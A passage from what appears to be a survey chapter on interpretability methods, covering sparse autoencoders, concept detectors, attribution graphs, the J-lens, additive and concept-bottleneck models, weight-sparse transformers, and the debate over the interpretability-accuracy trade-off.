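loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

Each fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and the matching unit-length column of W_d is its direction. The first term of the loss penalises errors in the reconstruction x̂, and the second, weighted by λ, penalises using many features at once. The model under study doesn't change.

The earlier triangle of features, which stores three features in two units, shows why the penalty helps. When only feature B is active, the units hold −0.5 and 0.87. A dictionary with directions along the positive and negative halves of each axis needs strengths of 0.5 and 0.87 to reproduce these values, for a total of 1.37. A dictionary that contains B's own direction needs only a strength of 1. Both reconstruct the values exactly, but the dictionary with the true feature has the lower penalty. This works because the features are rarely active together,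 which is also why it is worthwhile for a network to overlap them.

The autoencoder's features come without labels, so a person or another language model looks at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and suggests a label. Researchers test the label by changing the feature's strength inside the original model, adding a multiple of its direction to x, and seeing how the output changes.

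*Aggregate and conquer* (Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues, 2025) recounts the best-known test, which involved the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to about 34 million features on one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its usual maximum, the model kept mentioning the bridge and even identified itself as the bridge.

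This is strong evidence that the direction can affect the output in the way its label suggests, but weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the direction, because a strength of ten times the maximum never occurs naturally.

### What the autoencoders miss

The penalty used to find the features also distorts them. For a single feature with true strength s and recovered strength f, the loss is (s − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = s − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, a feature of strength 1 comes out as 0.9, and any feature weaker than 0.1 comes out as 0. Newer autoencoders avoid this shrinkage, for example by keeping a fixed number of the strongest features, but they still miss many weak ones.

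Autoencoders lose considerable information when they reconstruct the activations of large models. Anthropic's autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in Claude 3 Sonnet's activations unexplained. In the same year, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

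A sparse description can also differ from the one the network uses. Suppose a network represents "red" and "triangle" in directions at right angles, and every triangle in the data is red. With separate features, the penalty for a red triangle adds two strengths of 1, for a total of 2. A single "red triangle" feature needs a strength of only √2, or about 1.41, so training favours the combined feature even if later layers use colour and shape separately.

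Being able to label a feature is a poor check on these problems. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on the activations of transformers with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well on an automated test of interpretability as features from trained transformers. A random network's activations still depend on the input word, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word, which is easy to label but isn't evidence of anything the network learned.

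Another test used artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Anton Korznikov and colleagues reported in 2026 that autoencoders explained 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 9% of the true features. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the dictionary is right.

Autoencoders have also performed worse than hoped in some practical uses. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations detected harmful requests better than one that used autoencoder features. The team cut back its research on autoencoders.

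Defenders of autoencoders answer this last objection well by pointing out that an autoencoder can find a concept nobody thought to look for, while a classifier needs someone to choose the concept and supply labelled examples. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still calls autoencoders "useful and great but somewhat limited and flawed" in a contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

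The random-network result is less damaging if researchers judge features by the effects of intervening on them instead of by their labels. Heap and colleagues also found signs that features from trained networks were more abstract, whereas those from random networks mostly tracked single words. Neither point removes the reconstruction error. Finding an autoencoder feature for a concept can support the claim that the concept is present in a model, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the concept is missing.

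### Concept directions from labelled prompts

People who already know which concept they want to find can use labels. Beaglehole and colleagues do this with recursive feature machines, which learn features without backpropagation. They collect prompts with and without the concept, sometimes as few as 64, and record a language model's activations at every layer. For each layer, they train a recursive feature machine to predict the label, and take the main direction of its AGOP as the concept's direction. They then combine the layers' results into one detector.

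They tested it on HaluEval and FAVA, two collections of text in which some passages contain hallucinations (false statements made up by a language model). The table gives the percentage of passages each method classified correctly. All but one of the methods used Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

| Method | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive feature machines, all layers | 93.8 | 68.4 |
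| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5 | 61.4 |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9 | 66.1 |
| Asking GPT-4o | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Asking Llama itself | 60.0 | 54.3 |

On HaluEval, Llama was right 60% of the time when asked, while a detector using its activations was right 93.8% of the time. Llama's activations therefore contained information that wasn't reflected in its answers. Part of the gap may exist because the detector was trained on labelled examples and could have learned quirks of the dataset.

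The choice of detector mattered little on HaluEval. Simple regression did almost as well, so a weighted sum could capture most of the useful information. The differences on FAVA were larger, but those scores have a margin of error of about 4 points.

A detector can also find information that the model never uses. To show that a direction affects the output, Beaglehole and colleagues added a multiple of it to the activations at every layer while the model generated text. This changed the language, the programming language or the style of the text, and adding two directions together could produce, for example, dishonest answers in Shakespearean English. But steering a model towards a style doesn't show how the model normally produces that style.

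### Attribution graphs

To explain a model's answer, researchers need to know how its features affect one another. An attribution graph shows these effects for a single prompt. Its nodes are features from a dictionary like an autoencoder's, and each arrow shows how much one feature contributed to a later one.

Like backpropagation, the calculation uses derivatives. If researchers hold the attention patterns and a few other quantities at the values they had for the prompt, one feature's effect on a later feature is close to linear. The earlier feature's contribution is its strength multiplied by the rate at which the later feature's input changes with that strength. For example, a feature with a strength of 2 and a rate of 0.5 contributes 1. Researchers discard the small contributions, group similar features and check the result by switching features off in the original model.

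In 2025, researchers at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, 5. The model combined the two to get 95. When it was asked how it had got the answer, its explanation was the school method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. Dehaene and colleagues cite this work as evidence that a model's account of its own arithmetic can have little to do with how it reached the result.

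The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come mostly from that quarter, and even these leave out part of the mechanism. Reconstruction errors appear in a graph as nodes without a meaning. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another, which for some prompts is the main thing to explain.

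### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published a way to read a language model that takes less compute and doesn't require training a dictionary. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) look for directions that make a model more likely to output a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

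They use backpropagation to compute how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the final layer, and average the result over many positions in 1,000 prompts. This gives one matrix J for each layer. For activations h, the scores for all the words in the model's vocabulary are then

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

where W_U contains the model's own output weights, norm is its final normalization layer, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues call this the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. An older method, the logit lens, leaves J out and so assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the last.

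Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranks highly in the J-lens at the middle layers. The researchers then swapped the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, if the activations contained 3 units of "spider" and 0.2 of "ant", the swap would leave 0.2 of "spider" and 3 of "ant", and would not change anything at right angles to both directions. After the swap, the model answered 6.

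On 50 prompts that required an unstated intermediate step like this, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept had its effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against the possibility that the "ant" direction worked only because it resembled the direction for "6".

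The researchers also built directions for the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the same concept. They split each direction into a part made up of J-lens directions and a remainder. The J-lens part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on only 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-lens readings fixed. A small, readable part of the activations therefore had most of the effect on these answers.

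Other tasks don't depend on this part. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations for a question about a Spanish passage, the model identified the passage as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. The same change had no effect when the task was to continue the passage, and the model wrote fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines of text at the right width with no character count in the J-lens, where the count appeared only when a question required it.

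J-lens directions never account for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, and in roughly the first third of the layers the readings are mostly noise. The method can also name only concepts that match a single token. A fragile visual pattern spread over 10,000 pixels has no name, so the method would probably miss features of that kind even if the model relied on them. The J-lens was designed to find features that are close to words, so its success shows only that some of the features a language model uses are of that kind.

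Nanda's team reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. In his commentary, Nanda expects the J-lens to be moderately useful for suggesting why a model did something strange, but to produce many false positives. A blog post, *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, reports that the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at predicting the next word at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. The author, a self-described beginner, used small samples and notes that the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the method works equally well at every model size.

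*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) compares J-lens directions across models and finds that those of language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. Models whose individual numbers look unrelated may therefore still arrange concepts in similar ways. The paper also extends the comparison to video models.

### From a feature to an explanation

Researchers only have to show that something in the network varies with a concept to find a feature. To show that the feature has a causal role, they have to change it and observe the expected change in the output. Explaining a whole behaviour also requires knowing how the network computes and combines its features, well enough to predict its outputs on new inputs.

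| Model | Features found | Evidence of a causal role | Behaviour explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer, 227,000 weights | Waves at five frequencies | Removing them destroys its accuracy | Nearly all of modular addition |
| Open language models, 8 to 70 billion parameters | Directions for chosen concepts | Adding them changes the text | None completely |
| Commercial Claude models, size not public | Millions of dictionary features and a J-lens direction for each token | Swaps change 54–70% of answers on one set of prompts | Parts of the calculation for some single prompts |

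The rows differ in more than size. Modular addition has a short exact solution, and the researchers could test every possible input. Much of what a language model does, such as judging whether a sentence sounds natural, may have no short description in any coordinates.

Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their analysis had taken a lot of manual work and that larger models would need automated methods. Researchers have since automated much of the search for features, but have found it harder to explain the steps between them. Nanda distinguishes between finding a model's variables and finding its algorithms, and says that the J-lens finds only the variables.

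For the prompt "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the J-lens ranking at successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. This shows what the model computed and in what order, but not how the layers in between turned 21 into 42.

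## Constraining the features during training, and what it costs

If freely learned features make networks both accurate and hard to read, restricting those features during training should make networks more readable and less accurate. Researchers have tried several restrictions. On some medical records, restricting features does not appear to reduce accuracy, but a readable language model can need hundreds of times as much computation as an ordinary one.

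### One curve per input

An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

f(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

An additive model learns from the data one curve for each of its d inputs, so it does learn features, but each feature can depend on only one input. A person can read the whole model as d graphs. A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

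The curves often come from boosted decision trees. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal (2020) replaces the trees with small neural networks, one for each input, and trains them together. The weights of these networks are as meaningless to a reader as those of any other network, but each network computes a function of one input, so a reader can plot that function instead. Agarwal reports that the models are more accurate than logistic regression and shallow decision trees, and about as accurate as the best earlier additive models.

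The restriction rules out XOR. In any additive model,

f(+1, +1) + f(−1, −1) = f(+1, −1) + f(−1, +1)

because both sides add up the same four curve values. The XOR labels add up to 2 on the left and −2 on the right, so no curves can fit them. Some additive models therefore also include functions of two inputs, which people can view as coloured maps. One such map solves XOR, but the product of three inputs defeats any sum of maps. With 50 inputs there are 1,225 possible pairs and 19,600 possible triples, and a function of three inputs is hard to draw.

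### The pneumonia case

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. According to slides by Verma and Gill, a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a random patient who died than for a random survivor, so random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

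A rule-based system trained for the same purpose learned that asthma lowers the risk from pneumonia. According to an article in Nautilus, the hospital's policy was to send pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, which worked so well that they almost never developed severe complications. The rule fit the hospital's records, but doctors who followed it would have sent some of their most vulnerable patients home.

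The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers also worried that it had learned others nobody had noticed, for example that pregnancy lowers the risk. They chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy, because they could correct its weight on asthma by hand.

Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using additive models that included pairs of inputs. The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also a lower risk for patients with a history of chest pain or heart disease. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says he believes the 1990s network had learned these patterns too. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-based system had not learned them.

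Correcting an additive model is simple. Suppose a patient's curve values add up to −2.2, including −0.4 for asthma. The predicted risk is 1/(1 + e^2.2), or about 10%. Setting the asthma curve to zero raises the total to −1.8 and the risk to about 14%. Predictions for patients without asthma don't change.

However, the graph doesn't show that a pattern is misleading; someone has to know how hospitals treat asthma. The right correction also depends on the model's purpose. In slides from a talk, Caruana (2022) describes the uncorrected model as good for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care. It must be corrected before doctors use it to choose treatments.

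In another talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for HealthCare*, Caruana says that his additive models are "often as accurate as full complexity models", though he is judging a method he developed. If this holds for pneumonia, the 1990s researchers gave up accuracy because their readable model could fit only straight-line relationships, and a more flexible readable model would have avoided most of the loss.

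### Predicting named concepts first

An additive model is of little use for photographs, because a graph of the effect of one pixel's brightness would mean nothing to a reader. In a concept bottleneck model, one part of the network, g, predicts named concepts such as "bone spur" from the picture, and another part, f, predicts the label from those concepts alone.

The training data must contain the correct concepts as well as the correct labels. When both parts train together, the loss is

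L = L_label + λ Σⱼ L_concept,ⱼ

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, also tried training g and f separately. In their independent version, f learns from the true concepts. In their sequential version, f learns from the concepts that g predicts.

They tested these models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had recorded. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the errors on new pictures.

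| Model | X-rays, typical error in grade | Birds, share misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Standard, with concepts as an extra task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck didn't raise the error on the X-rays, where radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, it raised the error by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. The network in the last row learned to predict the attributes but didn't have to use them for the label, and it had the lowest error on the birds. So learning the named attributes helped, and the bottleneck reduced accuracy because it kept the network from using anything else to predict the species.

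A standard network's features matched the named concepts less well. When Koh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the bird attributes from its hidden layers, the classifiers were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

The restriction improved accuracy when the training data were misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, and then swapped the backgrounds in the test pictures. The standard network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Several species share each attribute, so each attribute appeared against several backgrounds and was harder to predict from the background alone.

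Only the last step of a concept bottleneck is readable. The part that detects a bone spur in the X-ray is an ordinary deep network and could rely on the same kinds of unexpected patterns as the lipstick detector did.

### Correcting a concept, and what leaks through

If a radiologist sees that the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur, she can set that concept to its true value and have f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error on X-rays from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Such corrections also test whether the model uses the concepts as named, because correcting the value for "bone spur" should help only if f uses that value as information about bone spurs.

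In one X-ray model, trained with a λ of only 0.01, correcting the concept values slightly increased the error. The model's values no longer matched the concepts they were named after.

Leakage is one way this can happen. Suppose two species of bird have the same value for every named attribute, including black wings. A bottleneck that passed on only a yes or no for each attribute couldn't distinguish them. But g outputs a number for "black wings", so it can learn to output 0.9 for one species and 0.8 for the other. Both numbers mean "yes", but f learns to treat anything above 0.85 as the first species.

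This lowers the total loss when λ is small. The usual loss for giving a correct concept a probability of 0.8 is −ln 0.8, or about 0.22, and a λ of 0.01 reduces it to about 0.002. Guessing between two equally likely species gives a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, which the hidden signal can almost eliminate. If a person then sets the value to 1 to confirm that a bird of the second species has black wings, f will switch to the wrong species.

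Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the jointly trained bird model, so its lower error may be partly due to leakage. They chose λ for high label accuracy, as long as the concept predictions also stayed accurate. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) uses the same value for birds and notes that the results depend heavily on λ.

The independent version prevents f from learning such signals, because f sees only true concepts during training. On the X-rays, it did slightly worse than the other bottlenecks before any corrections and better than them once all ten concepts were correct. Engineers can also add a direct connection from the picture to the label, which lets extra information through openly. Koh and colleagues point out that correcting a concept then no longer fully controls its effect on the label, because the direct connection may carry information about the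 same concept.

### Removing most of the connections

Nobody has a list of all the concepts a language model needs, so researchers usually restrict the form of the model's features and let training determine their content. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI method that sets nearly all of a network's weights to zero.

After every gradient step, the program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, keeping half of the weights 0.9, −0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 would give 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The program computes gradients for the zeros too, so a removed connection can return if its next update makes its weight large enough. Training starts with all the weights and usually reaches the final number of nonzero weights halfway through. In the sparsest models, about one weight in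 1,000 remains. The method also allows only about a quarter of the units to be active at once.

The limit on nonzero weights discourages the rotations described earlier, which mix features without changing the output. Two units that each receive one input need two nonzero weights. After a 45-degree rotation, both units receive both inputs, so they need four nonzero weights. Spreading a concept over many units therefore uses up connections that the network needs elsewhere.

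Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of units and connections that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average value. They required each circuit to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

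The sparse models' circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of dense models with equal loss on ordinary code. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has opened a string, and another records which kind it was. An attention head later uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the string.

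Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far. Two open brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average also falls to 0.1, so the model should wrongly close it with one bracket, as if it were a flat list. The researchers tested long lists, and the full model did make this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting this failure on new inputs is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than the circuit's size is.

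These three circuits were among the easiest cases. The researchers chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day studying each by hand. The main parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without knowing the task. In harder tasks, many units still had several roles.

### The price in computation

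For a network of a given size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the network wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. Engineers can therefore keep the circuits readable and recover the lost accuracy by using a larger network, but this takes more computation.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Modern chips are fastest at multiplying full blocks of numbers, so skipping scattered zeros saves little time. The researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

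They also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, about the size of AlexNet in 2012. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still describes this as a challenge.

To partly get around this drawback, the OpenAI team trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their hidden layers. When the team changed the sparse model's unit that represents the kind of quotation mark and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind. They describe these results as preliminary.

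### Independent tests of the sparse models

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on models trained on simple stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense model. On the third, distinguishing questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the reduction was smaller.

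Drori then checked whether the search could find a circuit for a nonsense task that the model doesn't do, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. When researchers switch off thousands of units and keep the best few, the remaining units can produce answers that the whole network never would.

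Another test used sentences in which "him" or "her" had to match the first of two names. In the examples used to search for circuits, one name was always male and the other female, so a circuit could also succeed by picking the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the circuits did this and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% in those cases, so it must have worked differently from these circuits.

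These failures reflect weaknesses in the search method, and Drori acknowledges that they don't show the sparse models are hard to read. Drori also set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Using zero gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a text the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the weight's effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose rules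 passed reliably on new text.

| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model trained on general text | 0.4% |

This supports the OpenAI team's claim that sparse training makes a network more readable, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights remain unexplained. Some may be unexplained only because the rules could describe nearby words but not meanings, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

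### Other kinds of sparsity

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, keep all the weights but allow only eight of the 8,192 hidden units in each layer to be active at a time. Their model has five layers and writes children's stories. To measure readability, they had a language model describe a unit from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to guess which of 20 other texts would activate it.

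The guesses were right 86.6% of the time for the sparse model and 60.5% of the time for a dense model with the same loss, compared with 50% by chance. A dense model with 8,192 units per layer scored 66.7%, so the limit on activity accounts for most of the gain. For 14 of 15 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 units reproduced the model's prediction.

The sparse model needed eight times as many units per layer as the dense model with the same loss. From tests on 35 models, the developers estimated that reducing the number of active units from 64 to eight requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss constant. If this held for larger models, limiting active units would add far less overhead than removing weights. But the developers ran these tests themselves, on small models trained with a single random seed.

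They also trained a dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each unit in the dense layer mixed about 150 of the sparse units, as superposition predicts.

Sparsity added after training has had weaker effects. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed 70% of the weights from a trained image classifier and then trained it further, which brought its accuracy back to within a few points of the original. The remaining weights formed more separate groups, but the circuits for recognising particular classes, such as the American alligator, were slightly larger than in the original model, where they used 15% of all units. Zhang required every circuit to match its own model's decisions equally well, and limited one of the distortions that Drori had found.

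The experiment shows that a network can lose most of its connections without its decisions becoming simpler, though it doesn't directly test OpenAI's method, which removes far more weights and starts early in training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) made the attention in a finished GPT-2 model sparse and found only limited overlap between the resulting connections and those the original had relied on. Studying a readable version of a model may therefore be a poor way to learn how the original works.

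### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people often give up interpretability without gaining accuracy. In a 2019 article, she called the trade-off between the two a myth, at least as a general rule. Her main evidence comes from tables with meaningful columns, where she finds that simple and complex models often perform about equally well after careful data preparation.

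Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will be arrested again. On data from Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

Rudin also has a general reason to expect readable models to exist. Many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. D'Amour and colleagues treat this as a danger, but Rudin sees an opportunity, because a large and varied set of good models is likely to include a simple one. For example, the evolved skull network draws the same picture as the trained one and is much easier to read. But a large set of good models may lack this variety, as with the 50 copies of ResNet-50, which were about equally accurate and all opaque.

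She is sceptical of explaining an opaque model after training. "You could have many explanations for what a complex model is doing," she told Nautilus, and people may choose the one they want to be true. Drori's nonsense circuit shows that this can happen even with a careful search.

Evidence from tabular data doesn't always support her claim. Nautilus describes an insurance company that asked Dmitry Malioutov of IBM for a predictive model. He offered a neural network and a less accurate model made of readable rules. The company chose the rules, even though every percentage point of accuracy mattered to it. But Malioutov's rules may not have been the best possible readable model, just as logistic regression was not the best one for pneumonia.

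The evidence against Rudin's view is stronger for images and language. The independent bottleneck misidentified 24% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for the standard network, and the weight-sparse language models needed at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones. Her group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and come close to the accuracy of ordinary networks. A person can see which parts the model matched, but a deep network still computes the features that make two parts count as similar.

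Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the inputs. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* points out that a model can have readable parts only if its inputs are readable. In a table of hospital records, people have done much of the feature design before training starts, for example when a doctor diagnoses asthma and records it. A network trained on photographs has to learn its features from the pixels, and people find those features hard to read.

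A concept bottleneck moves some of this work back to people, so any assessment of the method should count their time. Radiologists had to record ten concepts for each X-ray, but with those labels a bottleneck model needed only about a quarter of the X-rays to match the standard network trained on all of them. The labeling can be worthwhile when doctors already know the right concepts and images are scarce. But nobody knows which concepts to record for predicting the next word of an arbitrary text.
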